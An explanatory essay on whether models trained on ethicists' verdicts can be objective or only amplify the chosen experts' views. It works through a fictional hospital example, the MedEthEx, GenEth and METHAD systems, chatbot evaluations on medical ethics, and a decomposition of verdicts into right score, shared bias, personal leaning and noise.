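# Machine predictions of expert moral judgment: objectivity and the choice of experts

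## What the question asks and what "objective" can mean

Machine prediction of expert moral judgment means training a statistical model on the moral verdicts of a chosen group of people, then using it to estimate how that group would judge new cases. Researchers have built several such systems from the answers of professional ethicists. The appeal is practical, because ethicists are few and expensive, they disagree with one another, and the same ethicist may answer differently on a different day, whereas a model can apply one standard to thousands of cases. The dispute is over whether the model's answers can be objective or only extend the views of the chosen group.

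### A hospital and its ten ethicists

Suppose a hospital wants help with decisions about life-sustaining treatment for patients who cannot speak for themselves. It recruits ten ethicists, the expert pool, and gives each of them the files of 400 past patients. Each file records the patient's age and diagnosis, the doctors' estimate of recovery, the family's wishes, and anything the patient said beforehand about such a situation. For each file, each ethicist gives a verdict of "continue treatment" or "stop treatment". The hospital then labels the file with the share of the pool that answered "continue treatment". If seven ethicists gave that answer, the label is 0.7.

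The hospital then uses supervised learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. The program takes in a file and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its first outputs are arbitrary. For a file labelled 0.7 it might output 0.4, and the training procedure measures the error, commonly as the square of the difference, which here is 0.09. The procedure then adjusts the program's internal settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the files many times. Engineers hold back some files, say 80 of the 400, and use them afterwards to check that the program can predict labels it never trained on and has not just memorised the rest.

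If the model cannot tell a set of files apart, it minimizes its average squared error by giving each one the mean of their labels. A well-trained model therefore outputs roughly the average share of the ten ethicists who answered "continue" on similar files. The procedure compares outputs only with the labels, so if the ethicists had given the opposite verdict on every file, it would have produced an equally accurate model of the opposite view.

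A new patient is 71 and has been unconscious since a stroke, with a small chance of partial recovery and no written instructions. Her husband wants treatment to continue. Her daughter remembers her remarking that she would never want to live on a machine. None of the ethicists has read her file, and the model's output for her case is 0.8.

### What the 0.8 is about

On the most modest reading, the number is a forecast of the experts' actual verdicts. It means that about eight of these ten people would answer "continue" if they read the file this afternoon, which the hospital can check by asking them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this kind of forecast. They trained a separate model for each judge in misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, to find out which facts influence each judge and whether judges already follow predictable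 rules. They take no position on whether following rules is better, and a model could predict a judge perfectly even if the judge were unfair.

The hospital may want something better than the answers the ethicists gave that afternoon, when they had 400 files to get through and may not have consulted a neurologist. Their reflective verdict is what they would answer if they knew every relevant fact, had time to think, and were free of fatigue, confusion and bias. Part of the gap between the actual and the reflective verdict can be measured. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* dealt with judgments that need research and deliberation, where a single label could take five hours of work. The project therefore collected many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and proposed using the quick ones as noisy labels, or imperfect stand-ins, in a model that predicts the slow ones. A hospital could similarly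 collect slow judgments on a few dozen files. But five hours of research still falls short of full information, and nobody can collect a label from a perfectly informed ethicist.

There is also the right answer to whether the hospital ought to continue treating this woman. Ten informed and reflective ethicists could still be wrong about that, unless the right answer is whatever such people would settle on, as some theories of moral truth hold. The political claims that Ought's volunteers judged were true or false as a matter of fact, but it is harder to say whether moral verdicts are. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, ask whether moral expertise implies that there are objective moral facts, and observe that experts agree less on statements of value than scientists do on the key facts of their fields.

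Confusion arises when a prediction of one of these targets is read as a prediction of another. An administrator who reads 0.8 as "an 80 per cent chance that continuing is right" treats a forecast of ten ethicists' answers as a claim about what the hospital owes a patient. Nothing in the training justifies that inference, since eight out of ten ethicists may answer "continue" when continuing is plainly wrong.

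### Four senses of "objective"

The word "objective" makes the slide easier because it has several meanings but always the same effect, which Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, describes as "I endorse this and you should too". She distinguishes eight senses of the word, based on people's dealings with the world, an individual's reasoning, or the workings of a group, and argues that none reduces to another. She was writing about science, where "objective" is often taken to mean free from all values. Douglas would drop that sense even for science, and it is useless for the hospital because "Continue treatment" is a value judgment, and processing it doesn't change that. Of the remaining senses, four matter most for a model of moral verdicts.

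*Independent correctness* means being right regardless of what anyone believes, including the experts. Reiss and Sprenger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, treat the scientific version as faithfulness to facts, so a claim is objective only if it gets the world right. Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* uses a joke to test for this kind of objectivity. A child is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke doesn't work with astronomy. Someone who is glad not to live in the Middle Ages, because she would then have had false beliefs about the earth's orbit, is making an ordinary remark, since the orbit doesn't depend on her beliefs. Similarly, an ethicist who is glad not to have trained when doctors routinely overrode patients' refusals, because she would have approved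 and it was wrong, does not seem to be joking. The test shows how people treat moral questions, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to treat them that way.

A model can be correct without being objective in the other senses, but only in single answers. Suppose a model answers "continue" for the stroke patient because her family gives money to the hospital, and continuing is in fact right. The answer is correct, but it results from favouritism, a patient in the same condition with poorer relatives would get the opposite answer, and ethicists of different schools still disagree about the case. A model that was right about every patient could not give these two patients opposite answers, because cases alike in every morally relevant respect have the same right answer.

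Douglas leaves independence from all human knowers off her list because she thinks people have no way to check for it. Scientists can accept this omission because they have other signs of success, the most convincing of which is use. Researchers who make images with an electron microscope, for example, do not doubt that electrons exist. The hospital has no equivalent sign, since it can act on "continue", see the patient live for another year, and still not know whether continuing was right.

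*Impartiality* is freedom from self-interest, favouritism and similar distortions. The encyclopedia article *Impartiality* describes the most common account as requiring that like cases be treated alike, which conflates impartiality with consistency. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, which Jollimore discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, distinguishes the two. Roughly, a person is impartial in a given respect toward a group if the person's conduct in that respect does not depend on which members gain or lose. A coin toss meets this definition, and so would a model that ignored the file and answered at random. But such a model would give identical patients different answers and be right only by luck, and no panel of judges would agree with it.

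In Jollimore's example, someone tosses a coin to decide who gets an heirloom he has already promised to Phil. The toss is impartial, but many would call it wrong because it ignores the promise. Compromise can fail in the same way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch's defence of objective moral truth, describes two people who find a stray dog. One wants to care for it while they look for the owner, and the other wants to torture it. A compromise would be even-handed between the two people but would still mistreat the dog. Likewise, a score of 0.5 from a divided pool of experts may be even-handed between them without being morally right.

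*Consistency* is giving the same answer to cases alike in every morally relevant respect. Take a hospital that earns money for each day a patient spends in intensive care, and that sets its model to answer "continue" for everyone. No two like patients ever get different answers. Yet the answers serve the hospital's interest, many of them are wrong, and outside ethicists would reject them. (The model is impartial among patients. It stops being impartial once the group includes the hospital, which is why Gert's definition asks for the group to be named.)

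A computer can easily give the same output for the same file every time. Moral consistency, which means treating cases alike when they are alike in relevant respects, is harder because somebody has to decide which respects are relevant. If the files had no field for informal remarks, the model would treat the stroke patient as identical to a woman who had begged her children to keep her alive at any cost. Douglas calls a procedure objective in this limited sense, "procedural objectivity", when anyone who follows it reaches the same result, as in marking a multiple-choice test. Her general point is that such procedures remove individual judgment but not values, which still affect the choice of inputs and thresholds. Manchanda and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in law, where rules are predictable but may miss circumstances that a looser standard would take into account.

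*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces the wish to keep human judgment out through the history of scientific atlases, the picture books that taught anatomists and botanists how to see. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in using their judgment to draw a typical skeleton or an ideal plant. In the later nineteenth century, their successors came to fear that judgment and turned to photographs and automatic recording devices. Erwin Christeller, whose atlas of tissue sections appeared in 1927, left the ragged edges of his samples in the pictures to show that he had not touched them up, and he preferred crude mechanical colour to drawings. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. Its core was nonintervention, and atlas makers would give up accuracy to preserve it. The model's 0.8 has a similar appeal because nobody at the hospital adjusted it for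 this patient. This offers some protection against tampering, but it isn't evidence that the number is right.

Agreement among repeated measurements has the same limit. Early thermometer makers had no true thermometer to test the others against. In Hasok Chang's account, which Reiss and Sprenger summarise, they settled on air thermometers because those agreed best with one another. This gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the one that measured temperature most accurately.

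*Intersubjective agreement* is agreement among qualified judges with different starting points. Douglas separates agreement that emerges when people answer independently from agreement they reach by arguing with one another. The hospital's labels come from ethicists answering alone, so they could at best show the first kind. Such agreement filters out one person's quirks but not those that everyone shares, and Douglas warns of "group illusion".

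Suppose that Catholic, Buddhist and secular ethicists all answer "stop" for a patient with a severe physical disability, and that all of them, being able-bodied, badly underrate how good such a life can be. Judges with very different starting points would then agree with a model that reproduced their answer. But the model would be wrong about the patient and would favour people who resemble the judges. It would also treat her differently from an able-bodied patient with the same prognosis and wishes, which is inconsistent if the disability has no bearing on the case. The hospital can't solve this by including everyone as a judge. Douglas describes a tension between the competence and common standards that judges need and the diversity that would expose a bias they share. Someone has to decide whom to include, and the resulting agreement depends partly on that decision.

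### Amplification

Amplification here means making a pool's view sharper, more widely applied or more influential without making it more correct. Some machine-learning researchers use the word more favourably. Ought, for instance, hopes to amplify human judgment by extending what it can do, and to train fast systems that predict the result. The hospital is worried about amplification in the first, narrower sense.

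A prediction can be both "amplified" and "objective", as the hospital example shows. Suppose the ten ethicists share a tradition that resolves doubt in favour of keeping patients alive and gives too little weight to informal remarks like the one the daughter remembers. Suppose also that they apply it unevenly. One of them gives different answers on the same file in March and in June. On files like the stroke patient's, the share answering "continue" varies between 0.6 and 0.9 for no defensible reason. The trained model outputs 0.8 for all of these files.

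That is an improvement in consistency, and a patient has good reason to want it, because her treatment no longer depends on whether a tired ethicist read her file. But the daughter's recollection still counts for too little, now equally so in every case. Ethicists sometimes took such a remark seriously, and those exceptions have disappeared with the rest of the variation. If the hospital then treats every score above 0.5 as an instruction to continue, an eight-to-two split among the experts leads to the same instruction as a unanimous verdict. If forty other hospitals license the model, the tradition of ten people will govern the treatment of patients none of them will ever meet.

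In 1878 Francis Galton described a comparable method for finding the typical criminal face. He had portraits of individual offenders put on transparent paper and exposed a single photographic plate to each of them, so that common features reinforced one another and peculiar ones faded. The exposure times could vary by rule, much as an engineer today might give some experts more weight than others. Galton praised the method for its mechanical precision, and Daston and Galison say it was meant to take abstraction out of the artist's hands. But the plate could only blend the faces that somebody had selected, and blending them precisely could not establish that they belonged together as a type.

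Calling a model's predictions "objective" can also increase their influence in a less visible way. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work Reiss and Sprenger discuss, argued that officials rely on numbers when they lack the standing to defend their experts' judgment in public. A hospital facing angry relatives is in a similar position, and the relatives may be less likely to dispute "the model gave 0.8" than "our ethicists lean toward treatment." The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) warns that the "veneer of objectivity" on algorithms can obscure the value judgments inside them and so reduce accountability. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) cites a description of an employment-services system for allocating job training, which promised the "highest objectivity possible" because the system's predictions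 would follow people's real chances on the labour market. Such language draws attention away from the choices engineers made in building the system. Before it had a single score, the hospital had to choose which ten people to recruit, what to record in a file, and how to turn ten verdicts into one label.

Amplifying a view does not make it more correct, but the view may already be correct. A model that sends the ten ethicists' view to forty hospitals spreads the right answer if they are right about patients like this one, and a mistake if they are wrong. A doctor looking at the 0.8 cannot tell from the number which of these has happened.

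## Systems trained on the verdicts of ethicists

The hospital and its ten ethicists are fictional, but researchers have been building systems that learn from ethicists' verdicts since at least 2006. Three of them, MedEthEx, GenEth and METHAD, are documented in enough detail for a reader to trace the ethicists' verdicts through to the test results. All three are tiny by current standards. MedEthEx learned from four cases and METHAD from 69, so a reader can check by hand much of what these systems added to the ethicists' answers.

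### MedEthEx: a rule from four cases

MedEthEx grew out of Jeremy, a program that applied a form of utilitarianism and needed no experts. A user listed everyone an action would affect, rated each person's pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2, and picked a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied each rating by its likelihood, added the results, and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that they moved on from Jeremy because a good ethical theory must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists, as well as being consistent, complete and practical. Most ethicists reject a theory that could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Expert intuitions could therefore rule out a theory before anyone collected labels from the experts.

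Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties at once, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger. The team objected that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted an "objective decision procedure", an idea close to Douglas's procedural objectivity, and proposed to learn it from cases on which ethicists agree.

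MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the doctor or nurse must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The system scores both actions on three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in the field: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

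One training case is a man who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists chose to accept, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting and stores the result, (−4, −4, +3). It also stores the reverse, (+4, +4, −3), as an example of a wrong choice. The table shows this difference, chosen action minus rejected action, for all four cases.

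| The patient refuses | Verdict | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
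| simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The expert pool was very small. The verdicts came from a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus.

The program then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions which fit every right choice in the training data and none of the wrong ones. It found that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

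- it is at least 3 points better on autonomy;
- it is at most 1 point worse on nonmaleficence, 3 worse on beneficence and 1 worse on autonomy;
- it is at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy;
- it is at least 3 points better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

This means a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the patient would suffer some harm or miss a large benefit. Otherwise the doctor should accept it.

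The dilemma has 18 possible forms. The harm from going untreated and the lost benefit can each be nil, moderate or severe, and the refusal can be fully autonomous or not. The rule covers the 14 forms that were not in the training data, and 12 of these follow from a training verdict by a simple step. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when it means death, the doctor should also accept one that has less serious consequences for the patient, so the antibiotic verdict alone settles nine of the 18 forms. In the other two untrained forms, which resemble no training case, the refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The program applied the chemotherapy verdict to them, although refusing chemotherapy would have meant both harm and a lost benefit. Anderson and colleagues concede that such extensions can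 be somewhat speculative, and let them stand until someone enters a contrary verdict.

They also take the rule as support for Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, because it treats mild harm, but not a mild loss of benefit, as enough reason to try again. This support is weaker than it looks, because the ethicists judged only half of that contrast. They decided in the virus case that a mild loss of benefit is not enough, but no training case has mild harm on its own, so the system reached the other half by generalizing from other cases. Someone who doubts Ross would want other ethicists to judge a patient who faces only mild harm. An explicit rule at least makes this gap much easier to find than a set of separate verdicts would.

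### GenEth: learning a rule by raising its bounds

Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014) describes a program, also called GenEth, that starts with no duties, unlike MedEthEx, which came with three. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, marks the better one, and names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. For each action, every feature is given a whole number showing how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative). The program infers a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise a feature that is absent from the better action or present in the worse one. It then represents each action as a row of numbers showing how well the action satisfies each duty. The differences between the two rows are called duty differentials.

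One worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, an object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so subtracting one action's scores from the other's gives differentials of (0, 0, 2) for the right choice and (0, 0, −2) for the wrong one.

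Since every score so far lies between −1 and 1, a differential can be anything from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which make every action preferable to every other. It then raises them until the rule excludes the wrong choice. Here, raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, because the wrong choice has an autonomy differential of −2. After one case, an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

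In the second case the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The scores are (1, 1, −1) for taking control and (1, −1, 1) for leaving the driver alone. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the differentials are (0, 2, −2) for the right choice and (0, −2, 2) for the wrong one. The existing rule excludes the right choice and admits the wrong one. GenEth raises the lane bound to −1, which excludes the wrong choice but still doesn't admit the right one, so it adds an alternative condition. An action is now preferable if its lane and autonomy differentials are both at least −1, or if its lane differential is at least 1. This rule admits the right choice in both cases and excludes the wrong one.

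Later cases can add features or widen the scale. For example, the case of a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger adds the speed limit and imminent harm to people. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a missing feature or a difference of degree. Anderson and Anderson reason that such a difference must exist if both verdicts are correct. But an ethicist who had merely been inconsistent would also have to find a difference and could invent one, which would add noise from the verdicts to the rule as if it were a moral reason.

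The final driving rule, derived from six cases, also has gaps. Under this rule, an action is preferable if it does better at either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child, and taking control would hold the car in the lane. The rule ranks each option above the other, because taking control is better for lane-keeping and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm. The bounds are too low because none of the six cases raised them further. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything one would expect of such a car, and expect more cases to refine the rule.

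#### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave ethicists the same dilemmas as the system and counted matching answers. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. The test had 28 questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, responding to a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's.

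One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so they matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Sixty per cent of the questions were cases from the training data. A match on those is evidence that an outside ethicist shares the verdicts the system learned from, but only the other 11 or so questions test whether the system can predict verdicts on new cases. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but partly by directing the ethicists' attention to the features the system already uses.

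Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expect this to leave machines plenty of decisions to make, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. The limit keeps a system out of the most obvious controversies, but it does not protect against a shared bias, which produces no disagreement. Someone also has to decide when disagreement is genuine. At least one of the five ethicists disagreed with the system on 11 of the 28 questions, and a stricter reader would have excluded the machine from all 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that there was a consensus on all 28, because most of the ethicists sided with the system on each of the 11.

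The ethicists dissented most on whether to press a patient who has refused treatment. MedEthEx had addressed this dilemma, with verdicts that supposedly reflected a general consensus. The majority still agreed with the system, but consulting four outside ethicists was enough to show that the consensus was looser than the 2006 article implied.

The journal version, *GenEth* (2018), still argues that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists later work on how a machine can explain its choices and, from 2020, on bringing public opinion into policy decisions.

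### METHAD: 69 cases from the casebooks

METHAD, from the Technical University of Munich, covers a wider range of cases, from abortion to the withdrawal of life support. Meier, Hein and colleagues built it to recommend for or against a medical intervention, and described it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). The user fills in 20 items, including the likely effect of the treatment on the length and quality of the patient's life, the risks and the patient's willingness to take them, the patient's capacity to decide, how well any written instructions fit the situation, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. A user could enter the stroke patient's remark about living on a machine only through items like these.

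Some of the inputs are themselves judgments. Meier and colleagues warn that outsiders often underrate the quality of life of people with disabilities, and they encourage staff to fill in the form together with the patient. If a doctor still enters too low a figure, the recommendation is based on a biased figure, however good the ethicists' verdicts were.

The model is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node represents a named concept, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It passes this number to the nodes it influences, and the process repeats until the numbers settle. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention)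 to 1 (strongly in favour).

A genetic algorithm set the weights. It began with random guesses, kept the sets of weights whose recommendations came closest to the labels, combined them into new sets, and occasionally made random changes. The team chose this kind of model over a deep neural network because it can learn from few cases and ethicists can inspect its weights, for instance to check whether the connection between capacity and autonomy has the sign and strength they expect.

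#### Where the labels came from

The team considered three sources of labels. It rejected court judgments because law and ethics can diverge, and surveys of the public because they cannot reflect the detail of clinical cases. It chose cases of the kind that clinical ethics committees decide. To avoid local peculiarities, it took these from seven collections published between 1989 and 2017 instead of from the committee at its own hospital. The labels therefore depend on the judgment of the people who selected and wrote up the cases rather than on one hospital's habits.

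The book often suggested a preferred solution, which became the label. Where it did not, the team's ethicists specified what clinical ethics committees would most likely decide. A model that reproduces these predicted labels is therefore predicting the Munich team's predictions of other people's verdicts. The published descriptions of METHAD also give different targets for the model. Meier and colleagues say the goal is to replicate what ethical advisory bodies typically recommend. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, say the model approximates the answers of "our team of medical ethicists". These targets could differ wherever the team misjudges what committees do, and METHAD's test could not detect this because it compares the model with the same labels.

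#### Results

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this for three splits. They trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. They counted a recommendation as agreeing with the label if both fell on the same side of 0.5.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
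| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Each test had only 23 cases, so 75 per cent is about 17 right. The figure is also rough because the threshold ignores how far an output is from its label. An output of 0.55 for a label of 1.0 counts as right, even though it is further off than an output of 0.45 for a label of 0.6, which counts as wrong. On average, outputs on unseen cases were 0.23 away from the label.

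The 75 per cent figure is hard to judge because each case has one label and the article does not report how often a second group of ethicists would have given the same one. If two ethics teams agreed on 78 per cent of these cases, METHAD would match the Munich team about as often as another team would, but if they agreed on 95 per cent, it would match much less often.

#### How the ethicists defined an error

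Early versions of METHAD had trouble with refusals by competent patients. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who understands the consequences and refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. In cases like this, METHAD's score for treating the patient against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. This happened because the ethicists had recommended treatment in most training cases where it had large benefits and few side effects, and there were too few refusals for the model to learn that autonomy can override such benefits. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor, and the deviation shrank.

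Meier and colleagues describe this as reinforcing "correct behavior", and few medical ethicists today would object, since most agree that a competent patient may refuse treatment even if they will die without it. But the model's output counted as an error because it differed from the label. A team of ethicists who thought that doctors should override such refusals would have considered the early version a success, and if a later version had started to respect refusals, they could have added cases until it stopped. The correction brought METHAD closer to its experts' judgments, which was an improvement because the experts were right about refusals, but the procedure did not establish that they were right.

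Disagreement among ethicists also shaped METHAD, which leaves out justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. Justice requires a fair distribution of health care, but libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians have different ideas of what is fair. Countries differ too, as their guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Anderson and colleagues had also omitted justice from MedEthEx in 2006, though they hoped bioethicists might turn out to agree about it. Sixteen years later, Meier and colleagues found no consensus and left the user to decide questions such as whether a treatment is too expensive. Omitting justice is candid about the disagreement, but it means that METHAD can recommend giving one patient the last free intensive-care bed without any information about the next patient.

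Meier and colleagues offer METHAD as a replica of what ethics committees tend to recommend, for use in teaching and as informal guidance on cases too minor to bring before a committee. They do not propose using it unsupervised in the foreseeable future. They also do not claim that their labels are morally true. They write that even committees' decisions "cannot be regarded as morally objective", and Meier and Hein (2023) repeat the point in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*. IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, lists the project as finished on its page *METHAD*.

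### Commentaries and comparisons with chatbots

The project's website, Meier, Hein and colleagues' *METHAD*, lists 26 sets of authors who have commented on the algorithm. Klugman, who wrote one of the commentaries with Gerke, asks in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* about the 25 per cent of cases in which the algorithm and the ethicists disagreed. By METHAD's own measure, the algorithm was wrong in all of them. But a doctor with a new patient has no verdict from the ethicists to compare with the algorithm's, and so cannot tell whether they would have disagreed with it.

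Klugman also argues, in *Artificial intelligence soon could transform the field of clinical ethics*, that an AI system will never be a moral agent, because it never has to live with having ended someone's life, and that the appearance of compassion is not compassion. These are reasons to keep a human consultant in the room with the family, but they have less bearing on whether a predicted verdict is correct, since a system can accurately forecast the answers of ten compassionate people without being compassionate. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* recognises why such systems appeal to hospitals, which must recruit, fund and manage specialists to run even a small ethics service, but urges caution about the systems' transparency and the authority their recommendations would have.

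Since 2022, attention has moved from purpose-built systems to general chatbots. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares METHAD with ChatGPT, using a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023. A woman in labour refuses a caesarean section that doctors think necessary for her and the baby. ChatGPT discussed all four of Beauchamp and Childress's principles but treated overriding her refusal to protect the baby as ethically equivalent to overriding it for her own sake alone. The second would mean overriding a competent refusal like that of a Jehovah's Witness, so ChatGPT went wrong on the same kind of case as the early METHAD, although the two systems are designed entirely differently.

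Meier does not claim that this finding holds for later chatbots. The more lasting difference between the two systems is whose views they extend to new cases. METHAD learned from a known group of experts and 69 known cases. A chatbot learns from an enormous body of human writing, and Meier suggests that its answers may come to reflect majority opinion on many ethical issues. It can also give reasons, which METHAD cannot, but these may not be why it produced the answer. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite score and a verbal justification, and for now would leave real decisions to people.

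Newer chatbots do very well on some tests of medical ethics. In January 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 scored 22 out of 22 on a test of professional boundaries and DeepSeek scored 21, losing a point for an option that unfairly criticised a patient, according to BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026). Test-takers choose the best and worst response to a situation, and in at least one question the answer depends on how UK medical ethics treats confidentiality. A perfect score therefore means complete agreement with the answer key. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit of five models, used no answer key. It put 60 dilemmas to each model three times and measured how much the yes-or-no answers varied between models and between runs. This method can reveal inconsistency, but it would not show whether the models were right even if all five agreed.

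Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, went further and tried to make chatbots agree with a panel of five physicians. The physicians came from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, and none was recruited as an ethicist. The study used 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, some adapted from *100 Cases in Clinical Ethics and Law*, also a source for METHAD, and took the panel's majority answer as the standard. At first ChatGPT-4o matched it on 27 cases, LLaMA 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22, which is no better than chance. The chatbots agreed with one another almost as much as the physicians did, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. So the two groups were each fairly cohesive but held different views, and the study took the physicians' view as the target.

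The researchers then revised their prompts until they could not reduce the number of mismatches. ChatGPT finished with 39 matches, LLaMA with 40 and Gemini with 38. The researchers tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases that they used for the final score, so the result shows that prompts can make a chatbot agree with a panel on cases the panel has already decided, but not how well the chatbots would do on new cases.

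One of their examples shows how the tuning worked. A teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery but is not an emergency. Asked whether the surgeon can proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, which became whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority" to proceed. Gemini now answered no, because a child cannot give informed consent and a guardian must. The second answer is very likely right, but ChatGPT's rewording had already identified consent as the issue, and a doctor who knew to ask about consent would have little need for the chatbot.

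## What a model keeps and what it discards from its experts' judgments

However a system learns from experts, training brings its answers closer to their verdicts, errors included. Suppose the hospital's ethicists now give each file a score from 0 (certainly stop treatment) to 1 (certainly continue), and suppose for the moment that every file has a right score. Any single verdict is then the sum of four parts:

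*verdict = right score + shared bias + personal leaning + momentary noise*

Shared bias is the gap between the right score and the average score ethicists of this kind would give. Personal leaning is the gap between that average and the score one ethicist usually gives. Momentary noise is whatever makes the same ethicist answer differently on another day, such as tiredness or the file she read just before. If the right score is 0.50 and the shared bias is 0.15, the average ethicist gives 0.65. An ethicist who leans 0.20 toward stopping usually gives 0.45, but momentary noise of 0.10 might raise her score to 0.55 one afternoon.

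### What averaging removes

Suppose the ethicists share a bias of 0.15 on every file. The standard deviation, or typical spread, is 0.20 for personal leanings and 0.10 for momentary noise. Both average zero and are independent of each other, so the squares of the three numbers add. The mean squared error of an ethicist picked at random is 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.0225 + 0.0400 + 0.0100 = 0.0725.

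A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average verdict for files of the same kind. This is because its average squared distance from the verdicts is their variance, which training cannot change, plus (output − average verdict)², which training can reduce to zero. In a large pool, the ethicists' individual leanings and the noise cancel, so the average verdict is the right score plus a shared bias of 0.15. The model's mean squared error against the right score is therefore 0.0225, which is 69 per cent lower than a single ethicist's. More files or a bigger network would not reduce this error, because every label contains the shared bias.

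Over hundreds of files, the momentary noise in the ten ethicists' judgments nearly cancels, but each ethicist's leaning stays the same from file to file. The average of their leanings has a typical size of 0.20/√10, or about 0.06, which adds 0.004 to the model's mean squared error. The hospital could reduce this error by recruiting more ethicists, but not by having the same ten read more files.

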